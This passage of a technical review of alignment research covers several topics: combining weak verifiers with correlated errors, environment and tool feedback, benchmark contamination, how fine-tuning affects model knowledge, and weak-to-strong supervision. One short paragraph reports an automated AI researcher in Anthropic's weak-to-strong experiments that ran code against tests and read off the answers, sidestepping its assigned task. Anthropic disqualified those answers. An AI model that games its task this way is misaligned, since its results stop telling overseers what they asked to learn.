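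Guan and colleagues think that no single verifier is enough. Programs give consistent verdicts but work poorly in complex, changing situations, while model judges adapt better but give less certain verdicts. They therefore propose using several verifiers together, citing learning theory to support the claim that many weak verifiers can be combined into a reliable one.

That claim depends on how much the verifiers' errors overlap. Five verifiers that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, are right 94% of the time by majority vote. If they instead all fail on the same 10% of cases and err independently on the rest, with the same 80% accuracy overall, the majority is right 89% of the time. Adding more such verifiers cannot raise that above 90%. Boosting, the best-known method for building a strong classifier from weak ones, avoids this limit only because each new classifier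 has to do better than chance on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. It also needs correct labels to identify those examples.

Goel and colleagues have evidence that language models do share errors. Their measure builds on one called error consistency:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where two models agree if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, the formula gives 0.5. The refined version also takes account of probabilities and of whether two wrong answers are the same. By that measure, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. If the trend has continued since early 2025, a panel of the best available models is a less independent check than its size suggests. Training makes this worse, because it favours whatever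 answers the whole panel wrongly accepts.

Guan and colleagues list three difficulties for combined verifiers: covering every type of request, sending each to suitable verifiers, and settling conflicts between verdicts. Errors that verifiers share are harder to notice than conflicts, because they look like agreement. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for weak supervisors of a student that learns linearly. Comparing the supervisors reveals how their errors differ but not the error they share, even with unlimited unlabelled data. In one of their examples, two situations look identical from the data, but the better way to weight two supervisors in one is the worse way in the other. Clean labels resolve the ambiguity, and the number required depends on the number of unresolved directions, which is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors. So a modest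 number of trustworthy labels may help a lot, but the theory gives no reason to expect that developers can do without them. Mixing kinds of verifier should help too, since a proof checker and a language model are unlikely to fail on the same cases.

### Society, tools and simulated worlds

The survey's fourth source, environment feedback, covers four different things. The first is simulated social interaction, in which language models play members of a society. Stable Alignment has these models discuss questions about values and extracts three forms of training data from the discussions: answers to imitate, criticism, and revised answers. The second is gathering values from the public. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, participants rated principles for a model to follow and proposed new ones, so that the list would no longer come only from the company's researchers.

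Tools give more definite feedback. A unit test checks whether code produces the expected output for a given input, such as whether a sorting program turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. In CodeRL, researchers trained a critic on the results of such tests, then used the critic to train the model that writes the code. In embodied tasks, the feedback comes from a robot or a simulated household instead. A model might try to put a cup in a cupboard, observe what happens, and learn from a record of its attempts.

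Cao and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Norms in simulated societies usually don't change as real ones do. Projects that ask the public have involved at most a few thousand people, who may differ considerably from everyone else, and opinions expressed online may not reflect what most people think. Simulated worlds allow far fewer actions than the real one, so skills learned in one may not carry over to another. These weaknesses affect values most. The agents in a simulated society are language models, so any mistakes they make about human norms will be in the training data.

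### How far checkable rewards have gone

Training with rewards from tools and known answers has since led to much progress, such as the large gains in competition mathematics by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero.

A proof checker can also supply the reward. Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train its AlphaProof system to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In July 2024, the company announced that AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean by hand. A program can check a Lean proof however hard it was to find, which is the kind of signal Cao and colleagues were looking for. But it can't check whether the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, so people still have to do that.

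Such checks have little noise, but *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* points out that they exist only where something outside the model settles what is correct. Even there, checking the result can fail to show how it was obtained. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiments, one automated researcher was supposed to get a model to predict whether code was right. The researcher instead ran the code against tests and read off the answers. Anthropic disqualified the answers because, although correct, they were useless as evidence about weak supervision.

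Values are much harder to check. If someone asks whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, a program can check that the reply mentions costs and stays under 300 words, and a model trained on that check will learn to do both. But the program can't check whether the reply is kind or gives proper weight to what the parent wants. For those qualities, developers have to rely on human preferences, written principles or model judges, which have the problems described above. The environment signals that scale best therefore mostly measure correctness.

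### Where the categories overlap

The survey's four categories overlap. Cao and colleagues discuss Self-Rewarding Language Models under inductive bias, because the model judges its own answers, and again under model feedback, because its scores become preference data. Constitutional AI appears under both headings, and under environment feedback because its principles are supposed to express shared human values. Collective Constitutional AI is an odd case of learning from the environment, since its signal consists of people's opinions.

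Some of this overlap is harmless, since a method can use several signals. But the categories confuse what judges an answer with where the standard for judging it comes from. In Constitutional AI, a model judges whether answers are harmful, using a standard that people wrote. Calling the method self-improvement hides the human source of that standard, which matters most if the question is whether a model still follows human values once people can no longer check its work.

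The verifier framework describes such methods more simply, because Guan and colleagues classify Self-Rewarding only once. In their scheme, a model samples answers, a language model verifies them, and preference learning is the feedback. The 2026 survey puts Constitutional AI under feedback generated by models and notes that humans wrote its constitution. Neither scheme has a category for who sets the standard used to judge answers.

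## Cao's experiments on what models know and what fine-tuning changes

If weak labels mainly bring out what a strong model already knows, it matters how much that model knows and whether fine-tuning can add to that knowledge. Boxi Cao has studied both questions.

### Stored facts or good guesses

BERT, an early language model from Google, learned by filling in words hidden from a text. Researchers tested its knowledge in the same way, with sentences such as "Steve Jobs was born in …". It filled in enough blanks correctly that some researchers suggested using such models as databases of facts. The usual test was LAMA, which takes facts such as a person's place of birth or employer from the public database Wikidata.

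Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, noticed that a few answers dominate LAMA, so a model that always names a big city will get many birthplaces right. They therefore built WIKI-UNI, a test of similar size with the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often.

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered by the five commonest correct answers | 48.03% | 7.78% |
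| Cases covered by BERT's five commonest predictions | 57.93% | 52.18% |
| BERT's precision | 30.36% | 16.47% |

The correct answers were now spread out, but BERT's predictions hardly changed. Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well, leaving only "… was born in …". In more than half of the relations, the predictions correlated above 0.6 with those for the full sentences. They concluded that the prompt's wording largely determines the prediction, and the subject only adjusts it.

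This explains why some odd prompts do well. On LAMA's questions about where people worked, the prompt "x was born in y" scored 40.25%, while "x used to work in y" scored 11.01%. The first prompt describes the relation less accurately, but it happens to produce cities in about the proportions that score well on LAMA.

Adding ten solved examples to the prompt raised precision on LAMA to 36.23%, mainly because they showed BERT what type of answer to give, such as a city. They did little to help BERT choose among answers of that type, since the correct one moved up the ranking in 33% of cases and down in 31%. Adding a passage about the subject raised precision from 34.83% to 64.13% when the passage contained the answer, but lowered it slightly, from 25.37% to 23.26%, when it didn't. When the answer was hidden in the passage, part of the gain remained, mostly where BERT could reconstruct the hidden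 word from the rest.

These results are a good reason not to use BERT as a database, but they don't rule out that it stored some facts. Always giving the most common answer would score 22.04% on LAMA and 1.68% on WIKI-UNI. BERT scored about 8 points higher than that on LAMA and almost 15 points higher on WIKI-UNI. Clues in names may have helped, such as an Italian-sounding name suggesting Italy, but BERT had probably stored some of the answers.

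### Biases in the tests

A follow-up, *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2022), used a causal diagram to trace how a test score can depend on things other than the model's ability. It identifies three biases:

- Models prefer some wordings. Prompts with the same meaning took BERT-large from 3.90% to 65.44% on which languages people speak.
- Models prefer some names. BERT gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America".
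- Models differ in what they have read. BERT's training data included Wikipedia, which overlaps heavily with LAMA, and GPT-2's did not. Further training on the same Wikipedia passages narrowed the gap between BERT-large and GPT2-medium from 16.5 points to 9.4.

The proposed correction is to average each model's score over many wordings and names. With averaging, the most common ranking of eight models appeared in 68.5% of 1,000 random selections of relations, up from 5.5% with random wordings. But averaging should do little to reduce the third bias, because a model trained on Wikipedia keeps its advantage however the question is phrased.

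Cao, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*, placed this work in a larger scheme with five stages: how models acquire knowledge and represent it in their parameters, and how people probe, edit and apply it. Its main benefit is that it connects problems that researchers usually study separately. For example, if developers edit a model to say that Rishi Sunak has replaced Liz Truss as prime minister, the model should also stop naming Truss when someone rephrases the question, and its other facts should stay the same. Checking this requires a reliable probe, and making the change precisely may require knowing where the model stores the fact. Cao and colleagues found limitations in every editing method they reviewed. Fine-tuning on just the new facts, for instance, can make a model forget others.

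### Right answers without the question

The experiments of 2021 and 2022 used BERT, GPT-2 and similar models, which are tiny by current standards. Newer models have far more knowledge, but measuring it is still difficult. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, gave 17 open-weight models multiple-choice tests with the questions removed. Guessing among four options should score 25%. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 89.2% with the questions included. Qwen2-72B scored above 50% on four of the six tests without the questions.

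The researchers considered three explanations. Shuffling the options barely changed the scores, which suggests that the effect did not come from models favouring certain positions. A preference for answers that are popular in general explains only part of the effect. Models with that preference should still have picked the same answers from among new wrong options, but when the researchers swapped in wrong options from other questions, Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 48.8% to 35.3%.

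The third explanation is contamination, meaning that the tests were in the models' training data. To examine this, Cao and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 15 MMLU subjects. When the model was tested without being shown the questions, its score rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, but only from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others.

So contamination can produce the effect, and the authors call it the primary cause. That claim is plausible but harder to establish for the 17 original models, because their developers have not disclosed enough about the training data. A model might also infer the missing question from the options.

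The authors propose removing any question that a model answers correctly in at least two of four shuffled attempts without seeing the question. Scores drop sharply on the reduced tests, but part of that drop is automatic. A model guessing at random would meet the criterion on 26% of questions, and the filter removes these lucky guesses too.

Other studies have found similar weaknesses. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025) describes models whose decisions depend more on the answer options than on understanding the question. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) used nonsense questions and found that models relied on an option's position, its label or the pattern of correct answers in the examples. Position may matter more there than in Cao's shuffling test because models can't use knowledge to answer nonsense questions.

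### Wrong answers that work better

In *Learning or Self-aligning?* (2024), Ren, Cao and colleagues asked whether instruction fine-tuning teaches a model new facts or mainly teaches it to express what it already knows. Mengjie Ren led the study. The difficulty is that a sample answer usually does both: it contains facts and also demonstrates how to respond. The researchers separated the two as follows:

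1. They showed a base model, one without fine-tuning, five solved multiple-choice questions from a field and then a new question. If it chose an answer with confidence above 0.5, they counted that answer as its parameter knowledge, whether it was right or wrong.
2. They built three training sets of equal size, shown in the table below.
3. They added an explanation to each answer, mixed in an equal amount of general instruction data, and fine-tuned the model.
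4. They tested it on unused questions from the same collection, on MMLU questions from the same field, and on MMLU questions from other fields.

They did this with LLaMA-2 at three sizes (7B, 13B and 70B) and with Mistral-7B, in medicine, history, engineering and jurisprudence. The last column shows Mistral-7B trained on history and tested on MMLU history, the case with the widest gap between the second and third sets.

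| Training set | Questions | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonious | Those the base model got right | Correct | 67.74% |
| Incompatible | Those it got wrong | Correct | 29.35% |
| Self-aligning | The same ones it got wrong | Its own wrong answers | 50.11% |

Across all models and fields, training on the model's own wrong answers beat training on correct ones by an average of 5.25 points on the unused questions, 9.78 on MMLU questions from the same field and 6.97 on those from other fields. Training on the harmonious set did better still, but that set contained questions that were easier for the model, so the comparison is less well controlled.

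The advantage of the wrong answers fails in three of 48 comparisons, although Ren and colleagues write that it holds across all evaluations. The largest exception is LLaMA-2-7B trained on engineering, which scored 26.21% on MMLU engineering after self-aligning training and 31.03% after incompatible training. The others are LLaMA-2-7B in jurisprudence (33.20% against 34.00%) and LLaMA-2-13B in medicine (34.41% against 36.05%), both on the unused questions.

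A second experiment supports this interpretation. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write out the facts needed for each incompatible question and put them in the training prompt, so the model could use them without memorizing them. Average accuracy across three models rose from 35.59% to 42.79%, even though the test prompts did not include such facts.

Other causes could also explain these results. Every answer in the incompatible set contradicts one of the model's confident choices, so a model could learn that its first choice is usually wrong, which would also hurt it in unrelated fields. Ordinary fine-tuning data would not have this effect, because a model already agrees with many of the answers. The base model also wrote the explanations for its wrong answers, while those for correct answers came from GPT-3.5 or the original dataset, so some of the benefit may come from training on familiar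 text. None of the tests repeated the training questions, so they measured damage to other answers, not whether the model had learned the new facts.

### How much knowledge fine-tuning preserves

Mixtures of self-aligning and incompatible data usually did better than either alone, suggesting that agreement with parameter knowledge was not all that mattered. The best proportions varied by model and field. Ren and colleagues therefore looked at how much each model's knowledge changed during training. For every test question, they compared the base model's ranking of the options with the fine-tuned model's. They then checked whether fine-tuned models with rankings closer to the base model's were more accurate, controlling for the base model's accuracy.

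The correlation was strong for Mistral-7B, at 0.78 to 0.82 across the three tests, and ranged from 0.56 to 0.87 for LLaMA-2-13B. For LLaMA-2-7B it was only 0.19 to 0.27 and not statistically significant. The authors nevertheless conclude that preserving the knowledge stored in a model's parameters is the essence of effective fine-tuning.

That conclusion is too strong. Training that damages a model will both change its rankings and lower its accuracy, so we should expect a correlation even if preservation is not the cause. The paper also measures how much training changes the probabilities the model gives each option, and these results fit the conclusion poorly. Self-aligning training changed the probabilities more than incompatible training did, both for LLaMA-2-7B (0.93 against 0.51) and for LLaMA-2-13B (0.68 against 0.34), yet it generally gave better scores. Ren and colleagues suggest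 that training only on a model's own answers makes it overconfident. If so, overall closeness to the original model is a poor predictor of scores, though keeping the order of the options may still help.

Cao's 2026 experiments, which included Mistral-7B, found that models could score high on MMLU without seeing the questions. Some of the "knowledge" that good fine-tuning preserves may therefore be remembered test answers. Contamination cannot easily explain why one training set beat another, though, since each comparison starts from the same base model.

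### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

One question in the survey is what alignment training does to a model. Ren and colleagues' answer is close to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. Under this hypothesis, a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, then learns during alignment which formats to use with people. Zhou and colleagues supported it by turning a pre-trained model into a strong assistant with only 1,000 examples. Lin and colleagues later found that fine-tuning mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic words.

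Critics reply that on many tasks performance keeps improving as developers add fine-tuning data. Part of the disagreement is about what "knowledge" and "capabilities" mean. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, given a model's parameters θ.

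A program here might be a prompt, some training examples or a small set of parameter changes, together with the code that applies them. If a short program can solve school mathematics problems using a pre-trained model, but nobody could write a short one that does so without it, then the model supplies most of the necessary information. In their experiments, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks.

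In their results, pre-trained models could reach strong performance, but getting the most out of them often took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, much shorter programs reached the same level. On this account, post-training makes existing abilities much easier to use, which is a large practical change even if it adds little knowledge. An important limitation is that the measure counts the length of the final program but not the work of finding it, so a small change to a model may still have taken a great deal of training.

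Post-training can also change more than format. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training altered the model's early layers and affected the quality of its judgements. The hypothesis held for how models represented the text, but not for the models as a whole.

### Training that adds knowledge

Developers can put new facts into a model. In *Memorizing is Not Enough* (2025), Xu, Ji and colleagues, including Cao as third author, taught LLaMA-3-8B facts about invented people and places. They used continued pre-training, in which the model is trained on more text, because earlier work suggested that fine-tuning on new facts can encourage false statements. Each fact appeared 20 times.

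After training on plain repetition of new facts, the model completed the original sentences about 95% of the time but answered rephrased questions correctly only about 20% of the time. Presenting the facts in varied styles raised accuracy on rephrased questions to over 60%. Using a fact in reasoning was harder. On questions that required three steps, such as comparing the populations of two places after working out where someone's spouse comes from, the model trained by repetition scored 3.7%, even with worked examples in the prompt. When the training text included explicit one-step reasoning about the facts, the model scored 49.3%, close to the original model's 55.3% on facts it already knew.

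This suggests that the form of the training matters, though it does not directly contradict Ren and colleagues, who used fine-tuning and did not test the facts they taught. Their incompatible set gave each fact in one question with one explanation, and the model went through it three times. Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, likewise found that the fine-tuning task affects how well a model takes in new knowledge. Updating old facts remains difficult. In *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025), the best models after continued pre-training scored below 2% on questions that required reasoning about the changes.

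Researchers are having a similar dispute about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. One test is to give a model many attempts at each problem. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. Training that raises the rate to 50% is very useful, but the base model could already find the solution. The case for a new ability is much stronger if the trained model solves problems that the base model never solves in 256 attempts.

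*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews evidence that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. For Qwen3, a short opening such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard training may struggle to go further because a model has nothing to learn from when every attempt at a hard problem fails and earns no reward. The paper argues that a curriculum, which introduces problems in a planned order, can take a model beyond its original limits.

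*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the type of training does not determine whether a model learns something new. Fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify what it already does. The difference between new and amplified behaviour is also partly one of degree, since an ability that appears once in a billion attempts is absent for any practical purpose.

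### Does the result prove that weak models can guide strong ones?

Ren and colleagues write that their conclusion "proves" that a weak model with less knowledge can guide a stronger one through fine-tuning. Their experiments make this more plausible by showing that wrong training answers can still be useful, but they didn't include a weak supervisor. All the wrong answers in the self-aligning set came from the model being trained, so they never contradicted its parameter knowledge.

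A real supervisor would make different mistakes. Suppose it is right on 60% of questions and the student on 80%, with independent errors. The supervisor would then give wrong labels on 32% of questions (0.4 × 0.8) that the student answers correctly. Ren and colleagues tested correct answers that agree with the model, correct answers that contradict it, and wrong answers that agree with it. They did not test wrong answers that contradict it, the combination that makes weak supervision risky. If contradiction is as harmful as they believe, these labels should be especially damaging.

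Burns and colleagues' successes with actual weak supervisors are much better evidence on this point. Ren and colleagues' study may help explain those successes, but it also used only multiple-choice questions, a limitation the authors acknowledge. Each question had one correct option, and the student could often pick it out before training. A supervisor judging a long research plan or a piece of advice has no list of options to choose from, and the student may not already know a good answer.
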